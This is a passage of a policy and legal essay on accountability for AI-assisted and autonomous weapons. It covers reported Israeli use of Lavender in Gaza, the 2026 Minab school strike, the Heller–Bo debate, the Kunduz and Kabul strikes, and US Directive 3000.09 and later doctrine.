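In Gaza the Israeli army mostly had reliable links and plenty of staff, so jamming cannot explain how little time people reportedly spent on each target. The best-known accounts come from the journalist Yuval Abraham, who wrote about two targeting support systems for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The Gospel, which he described in November 2023, recommends buildings to attack. Lavender, which he described in April 2024, rates how likely individual Palestinians are to belong to an armed group.

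Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told Abraham that Lavender had, at its peak, marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. About two weeks into the war, after staff had checked a sample of several hundred names and found about 90 per cent correct, the army allowed officers to adopt the lists without examining why the software had chosen each person. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm the target was a man. The sources also said the army accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander.

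If the error rate held for the whole list, Lavender had wrongly marked about 3,700 people. At 20 seconds each, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks. These figures are only illustrative, because the army did not attack everyone on the list and other officers may have taken longer. But checking that a target is a man would catch almost none of Lavender's errors, since a teacher or policeman wrongly marked because of their contacts is usually also a man.

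The Israeli army denies much of this. It said that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. It has been more open about The Gospel, and in 2023 described on its website how the system helped produce targets quickly. The two sides therefore agree that the software exists and that a person approved each strike, but disagree about what Lavender's output meant and how carefully people checked it.

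Later investigations supported parts of Abraham's account. Human Rights Watch concluded in September 2024 that the army's digital tools relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and might lead it to violate the law of war. In December 2024, *The New York Times* reported that an order issued on the first day of the war let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that each endangered up to 20 civilians. The army acknowledged that its rules had changed but said it followed the law. Neither investigation could trace a particular death to an error by Lavender. To do that, outsiders would need the name on the list, the reasons for that person's rating and the approver's notes, all of which only the army has.

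No officer has publicly faced trial for approving a target that Lavender recommended. The ICC issued arrest warrants in November 2024 for Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and former defence minister Yoav Gallant. But the warrants centre on withholding food and other supplies from civilians, and the court's public summary does not mention targeting software.

If the officers' account is accurate, though, it is fairly clear who should be asked to explain the strikes. Senior officers accepted that one name in ten would be wrong, and others decided how many bystanders could be killed in a strike on a junior militant. People made both decisions, not the software, and each decision affected thousands of people. The officer who had 20 seconds to review each name had much less influence on the result, although he was the one who approved the strike.

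### The school in Minab

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That day, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation later described its findings to reporters anonymously. *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) describes small mistakes that added up, rather than one catastrophic decision.

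The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation, describes how the error went uncorrected. By about 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the compound, and commercial satellite images from the following year showed bright paint and a football field. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system separate from the main targeting database, which continued to list the site as a facility of the Revolutionary Guards, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

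*The New York Times* had reported earlier that the planners used satellite images that were about seven years old and did not show the school. The dates don't quite fit, because an image from early 2019 should have shown the walls and the football field. Perhaps the planners' images were older, or nobody recognised what they showed.

Before the war, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming first strike, which left less time to finalise the targets. Staff used the American company Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 sources of data to support targeting. Work on target lists took minutes instead of hours, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that study how to avoid civilian harm, and no one from those teams reviewed the school.

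The Los Angeles Times reports that the Minab school strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Headlines that mention only 123 deaths leave out the adults. Common Dreams' *As Hegseth Touts Autonomous Warfare Command, Human Rights Expert Pushes Civilian Protections* puts the number of children and staff killed at 155. The Iranian state broadcaster gives 168 in Press TV's *Pentagon delays standard intelligence review into Minab school massacre* (2026), and the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Pentagon Yet to Launch Final Phase of Probe Into Deadly Strike* (2026), relaying CNN, gives more than 170. A precise count would have been difficult because the explosions left no body intact and searchers recovered more than 1,000 human remains, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*. "More than 150" is therefore the safest figure, though the true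 toll may be about 170.

News coverage of AI's role has tended to merge three claims. The first is that staff used Maven to prepare targets for the campaign, which several officials have said and Palantir does not seem to dispute. The second is that some staff at Central Command, the headquarters that ran the campaign, checked less carefully because they expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence. This would be automation bias, specifically an error of omission, but the claim comes from anonymous officials. The third is that the software chose the school or mistook it for a barracks, which nobody has shown. People had entered the wrong label in the database years earlier, and Maven used the data it contained.

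Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the quality of the data or for detecting faulty intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the mistake. But after the strike, the company added tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and one source said they had already found some anomalies. This suggests that software could have helped prevent the strike if someone had asked for such a check earlier. The officials may also have had a motive to stress Maven's role, since those who approved the target look less careless if everyone else trusted the system too.

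A Tomahawk flies to a target that people have selected, so the weapon was not autonomous in the relevant sense. The school was a building that would still have been there a day later, so looking at a recent commercial image before the strike would have been a feasible precaution.

In March, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, ordered the Pentagon's full investigation of the deadly school strike in Iran. By June it was in its final stages, according to KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026), but in July CNN reported that the last phase had not begun. These accounts may refer to different inquiries, as Press TV's version concerns a standard review of the intelligence rather than the whole investigation. In September, officials said the investigation had been nearly complete for several months, but the Pentagon had not published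 a report and the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility.

A UN fact-finding mission was less hesitant, and in September it found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, both in Minab and in a strike the same day that killed 22 people in Lamerd. The Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding. A White House spokeswoman responded that the UN Human Rights Council had "accomplished nothing for human rights".

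"Reasonable grounds" is also a much lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. If the people who approved the strike honestly believed that the school was a military site, a prosecutor would have to prove at least that they were reckless, and the many small mistakes make it hard to say who was. The case for state responsibility is much stronger, because the missiles were American and a state that attacks a fixed building without looking at a recent image has probably not done everything feasible to verify its target.

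### When no link or log survives

In none of these cases has anyone proven that a machine caused an unlawful death by choosing a target no person had chosen or approved. In Zaporizhzhia people picked the fuel station, in Gaza they reportedly set the standards for approval, and in Minab they left a school on a list of military sites. The deadliest reported mistakes came from systems with a human in the loop. This supports the view that investigators should look first at decisions made long before the strike.

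If autonomous weapons killed the wrong people, we would probably not hear about it, so a lack of reports doesn't show that this rarely happens. The Bakhmut test became public two years after it took place, and only because a developer talked about it. If one of his ten drones had killed a farmer, the operators would have seen nothing, the drone would have destroyed itself, and anyone who found the body would have assumed that a person had been piloting the drone.

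Gerald Mako argues similarly in Small Wars Journal that weapons with little or no data link may leave no operator logs or video, making violations harder to verify and easier to deny. In an article presented in the Asser Institute's *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules* (2026), the legal scholar León Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that current proposals for regulation do not address weapons that operate where nobody can observe them. He wants enforceable duties for states that deploy unpredictable weapons, and liability for the companies that develop them.

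The cases differ a great deal in what evidence is left and who has it.

| Case | What could show how the decision was made | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Libya | Settings or logs of the munitions, if any survive | The forces that used them, or nobody |
| Bakhmut | The unit's orders, and video of the aftermath | Ukrainian forces |
| Zaporizhzhia | Memory of drones that failed to explode | Ukrainian investigators |
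| Gaza | Lavender's ratings and the approvers' notes | The Israeli army |
| Minab | The targeting database and staff records | The Pentagon |

Zaporizhzhia is the only case in which the victims' side has records from the machine itself. It got them by luck, because some drones did not explode and the Russians had not encrypted the computers inside. An army can encrypt the computers in future drones to keep its target list secret, and it has good military reasons to do so.

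Even if the radio link is lost, mission settings stored at the control station survive when the drone explodes. They would show who sent the drone there and what it was supposed to attack, but not why it attacked a farmer rather than a soldier.

The missile strike on the school in Minab shows the limits of such records. The United States seems to have plenty of records of how the school became a target, and some Pentagon staff knew within hours that an American missile had hit it. But seven months later, the victims' families still depended for information on what anonymous officials chose to tell reporters.

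## Whether accountability is weaker than when humans make the mistakes

People made the mistake in Minab, and nobody has publicly answered for it. If human mistakes in war usually end this way, it is unclear why the same outcome after a machine's mistake should count against autonomous weapons. Kevin Jon Heller, a professor of international law at Copenhagen who advises the ICC's prosecutor on war crimes, bases an argument on this point.

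### Heller's comparison

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will produce accountability gaps. He argues that these matter only if they are larger than the gaps that already exist when human soldiers do all the fighting. A ban would leave the fighting to human soldiers, so anyone who supports a ban because of its consequences has to compare the two sets of gaps.

Heller says the problem of many hands "cannot be dismissed" but is overstated. Someone who deliberately uses an autonomous weapon to murder civilians will probably leave a trace of his orders or programming in the machine. A prosecutor needs only one guilty person, and the more people are involved, the more likely it is that one of them knew about the danger. In his example, a weapon confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who launched it did not know this could happen, but the programmer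 who tested its object recognition did. Heller thinks a court could convict the programmer of aiding and abetting a war crime.

A court probably could not convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. That normally requires somebody else to commit the crime, and on Heller's own account the officer committed none. The Rome Statute also requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and a programmer who merely kept quiet about a fault probably had no such purpose.

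Heller mainly argues that people who make honest mistakes escape conviction for war crimes, just as the people behind an autonomous weapon do when it makes an error that nobody foresaw. For example, a soldier might destroy a Red Cross ambulance that he believes is an enemy tank, or a drone operator might kill mourners at a funeral because he takes them for Taliban fighters. A rocket crew might fire at an ammunition depot with few civilians nearby, and dozens more might arrive while the rocket is in the air. None of these people has the mental element of a war crime, and Heller adds that this is true even if the soldier's belief was grossly negligent. The people behind the autonomous weapon lack it too. Command responsibility also fails in both situations, because it requires a crime.

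Heller finds only one gap that is special to autonomous weapons. It arises when somebody is guilty, investigators cannot find out who, and the culprit's group is outside any chain of command. He expects this to be very rare. In the 2006 case of Naser Orić, a Bosnian commander, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that prosecutors need not identify the perpetrators if they can show that the perpetrators belonged to a unit under the defendant's control. If the culprit must have been one of a company's programmers, Heller thinks a court could try the executive in charge of them.

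The remaining question is whether autonomous weapons will make unpunishable errors more often than soldiers do. Heller expects them to make fewer in the long run. He cites the legal scholar Gregory McNeal's estimate that misidentification caused 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, and a lower estimate of 50 per cent for Afghanistan. These figures show how often people make mistakes, but they don't show that machines will make fewer.

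Counting errors also ignores how likely each one is to be punished. Suppose human crews kill civilians by mistake in 100 strikes during a war, and the army disciplines somebody after 10 of them. Autonomous weapons would have made only 60 such mistakes, but the army would have disciplined no one, because nobody would have been in a position to be careless at the last moment. The number of strikes that nobody answers for falls from 90 to 60, which is an improvement by Heller's measure, but the chance that somebody is disciplined for a mistake falls from 10 per cent to zero. Heller regards the accountability objection as mainly about deterrence, and the chance of being punished themselves is what deters officers and engineers from carelessness. If that chance disappears, they may take less care, and the number of mistakes may rise above 60.

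### What each side concedes

Marta Bo, who doubted that a recklessness standard would catch people who trust their software, replied to Heller in the 2025 paper *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. She concedes it is "undeniable" that human decision-making has limitations and that an accountability gap already exists, and she thinks the gap extends beyond the crimes Heller discusses. She also agrees that courts have heard few cases about unlawful attacks.

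But Bo denies that the existing gap is inevitable. She draws on Oona Hathaway and Azmat Khan's article about "mistakes" in war, which describes how everyone involved in a strike can feel blameless. The officer who prepares the target thinks the commander pushed him into an unrealistically low estimate of civilian deaths. The commander thinks he relied on good information and stayed within the permitted limits. Both can blame the intelligence. Bo suspects the word "mistake" often hides failures that an army could correct, and she expects software to give everyone one more thing to blame.

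Bo also disputes the comparison between human and machine errors. There are no good statistics on human targeting errors, so there is no benchmark for judging machines. Many errors also cannot be clearly attributed to either the person or the machine. She mentions "forced errors", in which a person makes a mistake that earlier faults in the system made inevitable. If an officer in Gaza had 20 seconds to check a name and approved a teacher as a target, it would be arbitrary to count the death as a human error or a machine error.

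In *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, Heller (2025) responds to Bo and two other critics. He calls the lack of benchmarks a legitimate concern, though he thinks psychological research and data on soldiers' shooting accuracy partly fill the gap. He agrees that researchers should study people and machines working together, and says Israel's use of Lavender and The Gospel gives "significant cause for concern". He accepts that autonomous weapons may never match soldiers in close fighting in dense cities, and says a state that wants to use such a weapon must show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in that kind of combat.

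The burden of proof is a bigger concession than it may seem, because a state can't meet it without the statistics on human error that Bo says are missing. But Heller doesn't discuss accountability in the rejoinder, so he doesn't answer Bo's claim that the existing gap is avoidable. That claim doesn't refute him, because states could punish careless targeting more strictly for both gunners and people who launch drones, and neither would then have the advantage. To show that autonomous weapons make accountability worse, Bo needs her other claim, that extra layers of software and staff spread responsibility more thinly. This is plausible, but there is little to test it on because, as she points out, nobody has yet prosecuted a war crime involving such a system.

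### Kunduz and Kabul

Conventional strikes show what accountability looks like when humans make the mistakes. On 3 October 2015, an American AC-130 gunship fired on a hospital run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) in the Afghan city of Kunduz, killing 42 people. The intended target was a building a few hundred metres away that the Taliban had reportedly seized. MSF had given the military the hospital's coordinates, and the hospital was on the no-strike list.

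The crew had taken off in a hurry without the list. Some of the plane's communications equipment failed, and the crew flew off course to avoid what they believed was a missile. When they entered the target's coordinates, the system pointed at an open field, so they looked nearby for a building that matched the description they had received and chose the hospital. They fired on it for about half an hour.

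US Central Command interviewed more than 65 witnesses and published a redacted report of its investigation in April 2016. It blamed human errors made worse by failures of procedure and equipment, and found that some of those involved had violated the rules of engagement and the law of war. The military took administrative or disciplinary action against 16 people, including a general. The measures included removal from command, letters of reprimand, counselling and retraining, but nobody faced a court-martial. General Joseph Votel, who headed Central Command, said that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts, and that the crew had not known they were firing on a hospital. MSF objected that the penalties were out of proportion to the harm and asked for an independent inquiry, which never took place.

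The Kabul strike came on 29 August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport. American forces had received warnings of another attack involving a white Toyota Corolla. They followed one by drone for about eight hours, then destroyed it with a missile. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the containers he had loaded into the car held water. The strike killed him and nine members of his family, including seven children. The Pentagon defended the strike until *The New York Times* reconstructed Ahmadi's day from security-camera footage and interviews. It admitted the mistake on 17 September.

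Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, reviewed the case. He found errors in carrying out the strike, poor communication, and confirmation bias (the tendency to read new evidence as support for an existing belief). The drone's video showed a child near the car two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He concluded that nobody had broken the law or been criminally negligent, and left discipline to the commanders. They recommended none, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted this in December 2021. The Pentagon blamed the process rather than any one person.

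Both cases support Heller on criminal law. Fifty-two people died, investigators identified everyone who took part, and no one stood trial. But Heller compares only war crimes, and after Kunduz the military also used penalties that don't require a crime, such as reprimands. If an autonomous weapon made a similar mistake and no one was tried or reprimanded, accountability would be weaker than after Kunduz and about the same as after Kabul. Both strikes also attracted far more attention than most. An ordinary mistake in a remote village may not lead to any inquiry, so the usual accountability for human mistakes is probably closer to Kabul's than to Kunduz's.

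### What an autonomous strike might lack

The investigators of both strikes could question people who had watched the target, and so could reconstruct what those people believed and why. At Kunduz they could trace the error from the evasive manoeuvre to the open field to the wrong building. In Kabul they could see how the crew took each stop and container as support for a suspicion they already had.

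Suppose an autonomous drone, rather than a person, had picked out the hospital. Investigators could still question the officer who launched it and the engineers who built it, but none of them would have been looking at the hospital. A log might record that the building matched the target profile with a score of 0.87. But the score would not reflect a belief that a court could judge honest or reckless, and investigators would have no one to ask whether they had noticed that nobody was shooting from the windows.

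People can also learn from an inquiry. After Kunduz the military retrained its forces on the rules of engagement, and officers knew that colleagues had lost their posts. Said recommended assigning someone in the control room to challenge the assumption that the target is hostile. Engineers can in principle correct every copy of a program at once, which is probably more reliable than retraining thousands of people. Heller adds that an army can train machines on more situations, and that it can never expose soldiers in training to a realistic fear of death. But every copy has the fault until engineers find it, and a commander doesn't learn from a software update when to refuse to launch.

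The investigators of the Kabul strike had witnesses, a clear account of what those witnesses had believed, and hours of video, yet nobody was punished. The absence of a person who watched the target may therefore make little difference to whether anyone is punished. It would matter more to relatives who want to know why a strike happened, and to an army trying to prevent another mistake.

### Blaming the operator or the machine

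The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where people blame the nearest human operator for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Her research on aviation, which Bo cites, found that responsibility stayed focused on the pilot even as automated systems took over control of the flight.

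A well-known example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian killed by one of Uber's self-driving test cars in Arizona in 2018. The software failed to recognise her as a pedestrian crossing the road, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to switch off whenever its own system was driving. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received probation. She was partly to blame, since prosecutors said she had been watching a television show on her phone. But her job was to stay alert while a machine drove, which people do badly, and the people who designed that job were never charged.

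A supervisor with a few seconds to abort a drone's attack is also convenient to blame, because his name is in the record and he had an abort button. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), which discusses civilian harm caused by military teams of people and AI, warns that such operators may suffer moral injury, lasting distress from carrying blame for something they could not have caused without the technology. It also describes the opposite danger, that the operation is so complex that the armed forces hold nobody responsible. A general could say that the software made an error no one could have predicted, and if the test results are secret, outsiders could not contradict him.

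Both can happen after the same strike, if the army disciplines the operator for not pressing the button and tells the public that the software failed. Either way, nobody scrutinizes the people who chose the weapon, approved its tests and decided how many drones one person should supervise. An army can do better. After Kunduz, those disciplined included a general, although MSF still thought the penalties were too light.

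### Whom the public blames

Public opinion can influence whether an army looks for a scapegoat. In *Autonomous weapons and ethical judgments*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2022) asked American citizens to judge a military strike that killed civilians, and varied how autonomous the weapon was. As autonomy increased, participants approved of the strike less and thought it less ethical, but they blamed the commanders and operators just as much.

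*The political viability of AI on the battlefield* (Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer, 2025) reports three survey experiments on a representative sample of the US public. Participants blamed the drone operator less as the machine became more autonomous.

These results have nearly opposite implications for Elish's theory. An operator has less control over a more autonomous weapon, so if the public blames him just as much, it is blaming him for things he could not prevent. If blame falls along with his control, the public is being fairly reasonable. The results may differ because participants had different people in mind. A commander still decides whether to launch an autonomous weapon, so constant blame can be fair to her but unfair to the operator. It would be useful to ask participants about the two separately.

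*Hazardous machinery* (Dawtry and Callan, 2023) gives more precise figures, although most of its scenarios were not military. In one experiment, 145 people each read eight short descriptions of accidents, such as a factory worker impaled by a metal rod. The descriptions were identical except that some called the device an "autonomous robot" and others a "machine". On a seven-point scale, participants blamed the robots 0.29 points more than the machines, apparently because they thought robots were more able to plan and control their actions. A repetition with 143 people found a similarly small difference of 0.35 points.

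Participants in the first of these experiments also rated how much they blamed a manager responsible for the workers' safety. The manager's blame was practically the same in both conditions (a difference of 0.03 points, 95 per cent confidence interval −0.08 to 0.15), so the extra blame for the robot did not reduce the manager's. Dawtry and Callan report the same pattern for a military robot involved in a civilian's death. People blamed the robot more when it was more sophisticated, but they blamed the humans responsible for its safe operation about as much as when it was less sophisticated.

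*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) gives more support to the idea that generals could avoid blame by blaming the machine. In one of its experiments, which did not concern weapons, blaming either a human or a machine reduced the blame that participants gave to the other. Participants mostly blamed whichever one had broken a norm. Dawtry and Callan told participants explicitly that the manager was responsible for safety, which may be why blaming the robot did not excuse him. If so, an army that publicly names the officer responsible for a weapon before using it would make it harder to shift the blame to the software afterwards.

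Naming an officer as responsible does not seem to make the weapons more popular, though. In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a later study by Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, 999 Americans chose between a remote-controlled and an autonomous drone for a UN-approved operation against insurgents. Telling them that military leaders would take responsibility for civilian deaths did not measurably increase support for the autonomous drone, but support rose quickly when they were told it was even slightly less likely to hit the wrong target. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China responded similarly to information about this risk.

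Like Heller, the participants seem to have cared more about how many mistakes the weapon makes than about who is held accountable for them. But they were choosing a weapon before anyone had died. Relatives of the dead might answer differently, and none of these experiments included them.

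## What armed forces' own rules require of commanders

A court-martial can convict an officer of dereliction only if she had a duty and failed to perform it, so accountability depends heavily on the duties an army's own rules give the people who approve and launch autonomous weapons. The United States is the most useful case because it publishes its main policy and is now revising it. Under good rules, an investigator could identify who had which duty after an unlawful strike and find a record of what that person did about it.

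### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Michael Horowitz, who co-wrote the paper on meaningful human control discussed earlier, then headed the Pentagon office for emerging capabilities. He said the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

It also does not require a person in the loop, only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which an officer may exercise before the launch. As Just Security points out, the phrase has no formal definition. A prosecutor trying to prove that an officer used too little judgment would therefore have no fixed standard to compare her conduct with.

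The U.S. Department of Defense's current directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), sets more precise duties for design and testing. Engineers must test weapons in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intended, or else break off or ask the operator for further input. Operators need clear feedback on what the system is doing and clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. The armed services must certify that operators have had proper training and watch for changes in the weapon or its surroundings that call for new tests.

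These requirements address some of the problems described earlier. If an enemy repaints its lorries, for example, the weapon should be tested again. But most of these duties fall on people far from the battlefield. If a faulty drone strays outside its area and kills someone, a commander who set the right limits has probably done nothing wrong, and investigators turn to the engineers and testers.

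### Who has to approve a weapon

The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires three senior officials to approve a new weapon before formal development begins: the under secretaries of defense for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest military officer. Before the weapon enters service, the policy under secretary and the vice chairman must approve it again, this time with the under secretary responsible for acquisition. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from these reviews.

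| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| A drone that searches a valley and attacks vehicles by itself | Required twice |
| A drone that attacks only targets, or a specific group of targets, that an operator has selected | Not required |
| A supervised system that defends a crewed ship or base against incoming missiles | Not required |
| A supervised system that defends deployed drones or uncrewed boats against objects | Not required |
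| An autonomous jammer that disables equipment without physical or lethal force | Not required |
| Mines and cyber weapons | The directive does not apply |

Treating missile defence more leniently is reasonable, since the intended targets are objects and there is little time to decide. But a Patriot battery defending a base is exempt, and Patriots have killed friendly pilots. Exempt weapons still need testing and legal review, and officials must document why each one qualifies, so an investigator would at least have a written record of that decision.

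The exemption for weapons that attack a "specific target group" is easier to interpret too broadly. The Pentagon's examples include a particular formation of enemy tanks, but Just Security notes that the policy does not specify how narrowly an operator must define the group. If an armed service counted all armoured vehicles in a valley as one group, a weapon that selects its own targets could avoid senior review. The word "particular" counts against that reading, but a clear limit would be better than a dispute over the word's meaning after people have died.

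A modified weapon, including one with updated software, needs both approvals again if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Retraining a neural network on new images could easily meet this condition, but an armed service could also call it routine maintenance. The services are responsible for submitting weapons that need review, so in practice the people who want an update seem to be the first to judge whether it needs new approval.

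The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the review "in cases of urgent military need". In early 2023, Breaking Defense concluded from a Pentagon statement that either no proposed weapon had yet required a review, or every weapon that did had received a waiver. It added that later official statements were more ambiguous.

Waiving the review may weaken the safeguards but make it easier to hold someone responsible, because one named official decides to skip the review and has to justify the urgency. A full review involves four officials in two rounds of approval, and each can reasonably say that he relied on the others and on the testers.

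### Two strikes on a bus

Suppose the Pentagon has approved an autonomous drone for attacks on armoured vehicles in open desert. A commander launches it at the edge of a town, and it destroys a bus.

The directive handles this case fairly well. Combatant commanders, the senior officers who run American operations in a region or field, must use these weapons in ways consistent with their design, testing, certification and approval. The general duty of "appropriate care" also applies to the officer who launches the drone. If the regional headquarters has passed the desert restriction down in its orders, an officer who ignores it has breached a definite duty. Comparing the places where the approval allowed her to use the drone with the place named in her mission order would show the breach.

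In a second case, she launches the drone in the desert, as the approval allows, and it destroys a bus carrying workers to a mine. She has followed the rules. The approving officials had a duty to review the weapon, but they may have seen excellent test results, and the engineers may have met every requirement. An investigator would find extensive records and many people involved, but nobody who had failed in a duty. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to concerns about accountability, among others, and this case shows why. But it may also be a case in which nobody deserves punishment, which no internal rule can change.

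The records might not explain the second strike either. The directive's general policy calls for technology and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit, but it doesn't require a weapon to save what its sensors saw or how its software classified each target. An army could comply by documenting the weapon's development well and still be unable to reconstruct a particular attack.

A larger omission is software that only proposes targets. The directive excludes autonomous systems that are not weapons, so its senior review does not seem to cover separate planning software such as Maven, which staff used before the strike on the school in Minab. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. That would bring the review closer to where the best-documented recent mistakes happened.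 It would also greatly widen the review, and officials might find it hard to say which database changes require a new approval.

### What happens after approval

The directive requires AI in weapons to be consistent with the Pentagon's principles and strategy for responsible AI. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined how development teams apply such principles. For its October report, the GAO surveyed one official from each of ten projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The projects included tools for surveillance and tactical decisions, and software that identifies targets.

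Most of the ten project teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the six responsible-AI guidelines in a 2021 Pentagon memo. But four of the ten officials said their project's requirements did not align with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable picture of the whole Pentagon, and some were at an early stage. Commanders rely on monitoring to learn that a weapon has started to make mistakes. Without it, a commander gets no warning to act on, and a prosecutor cannot later show that she ignored one.

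The office that helps teach staff about these guidelines was allowed to employ ten people in 2023. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the GAO thought it was unlikely to fill the rest. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, also noted that the guidelines come from a memo rather than a formal instruction. An engineer who ignores them may therefore not have breached any duty that a disciplinary board would recognise.

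### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

American joint targeting doctrine sets out how the armed forces choose what to attack. The Pentagon approved a revised version in April 2026 without announcing it, and the newest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg reviewed the new text, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's account.

A new chapter on the future of targeting in an official doctrine manual describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning that a person initiates each action. It envisages a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. It adds that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems". These forecasts do not by themselves authorise any weapon, but officers use doctrine to plan and train, so the forecasts affect what they prepare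 for.

The same document warns against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. An appendix on automation makes commanders responsible for the "priorities, effects, and timing" of attacks in their operational area, and for following the law of war and the rules of engagement, whatever automated tool they use.

The doctrine clearly assigns responsibility to a person, but that responsibility covers everything in the commander's area, so the doctrine does little to show what she should have done differently on a given day. Suppose software initiates 400 attacks in a week while her staff monitor them, and one hits a clinic. The doctrine makes her responsible, but to discipline her fairly, a superior would need to know how many attacks each monitor was supposed to watch and when they had to intervene.

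A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions," that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Just Security observed in July that the Pentagon had never directly said it was not deploying fully autonomous weapons; the official's statement comes close to saying so.

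However, the statement describes present practice, which the Pentagon could change without breaking its own directive. "Critical operational decisions" might mean approving each strike, or only deciding to launch a drone into an area with permission to attack whatever matches its target profile. Some American air defences can already select and attack missiles automatically, so the statement is accurate only if those defences do not count as AI or it concerns newer systems.

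### The order to rewrite the directive

On 5 June 2026, President Donald Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11) on the use of AI in national security. According to CSIS, the memorandum gave the defense secretary 90 days to issue an updated Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that so the policy would keep pace with AI. The memorandum followed a dispute in which the AI company Anthropic refused to remove contractual safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons.

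A week later, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to object to the haste. He credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within geographical limits and can be stopped. He feared a rushed revision would lead to civilian deaths and attacks on friendly troops. He also worried that an enemy could trick a poorly tested American weapon into killing civilians in an allied country, hoping the ally would then close its bases or airspace to American forces.

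Gallego asked six questions and wanted answers by 26 June. They cover safeguards, enemy manipulation, briefings for allies, and whether the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group has staff who work on civilian harm. He did not ask who would be answerable after an incident. That omission is understandable in a letter about prevention, but the revision would have been a good opportunity to settle the question.

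The 90 days ended on 3 September. Three months later, it was still unclear whether the Pentagon had issued the new directive, and press coverage had not described its contents. The lack of news is only weak evidence that the revision is late, because the targeting doctrine had been in force for about two months before journalists found out about it. Until a new text appears, outsiders can judge American policy only by the 2023 version.

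The Pentagon has been more open about its plans to use such weapons. In September, Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials want to nominate its commander by 7 January 2027 and have it working by 1 October. A single headquarters could make responsibility clearer if its commander had to certify each weapon's known faults. But the command's approved mission, which Vincent quotes, concerns building cheap uncrewed forces quickly and does not mention certification.

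### "Ultimate human responsibility"

Congress may write some of these rules into law. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defence authorisation bill. One provision would require the Pentagon to design and use autonomous weapons and military AI so that commanders and operators can exercise "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, attribute the provision to Senator Mark Kelly. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the text to a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and substantial parts to Kelly's.

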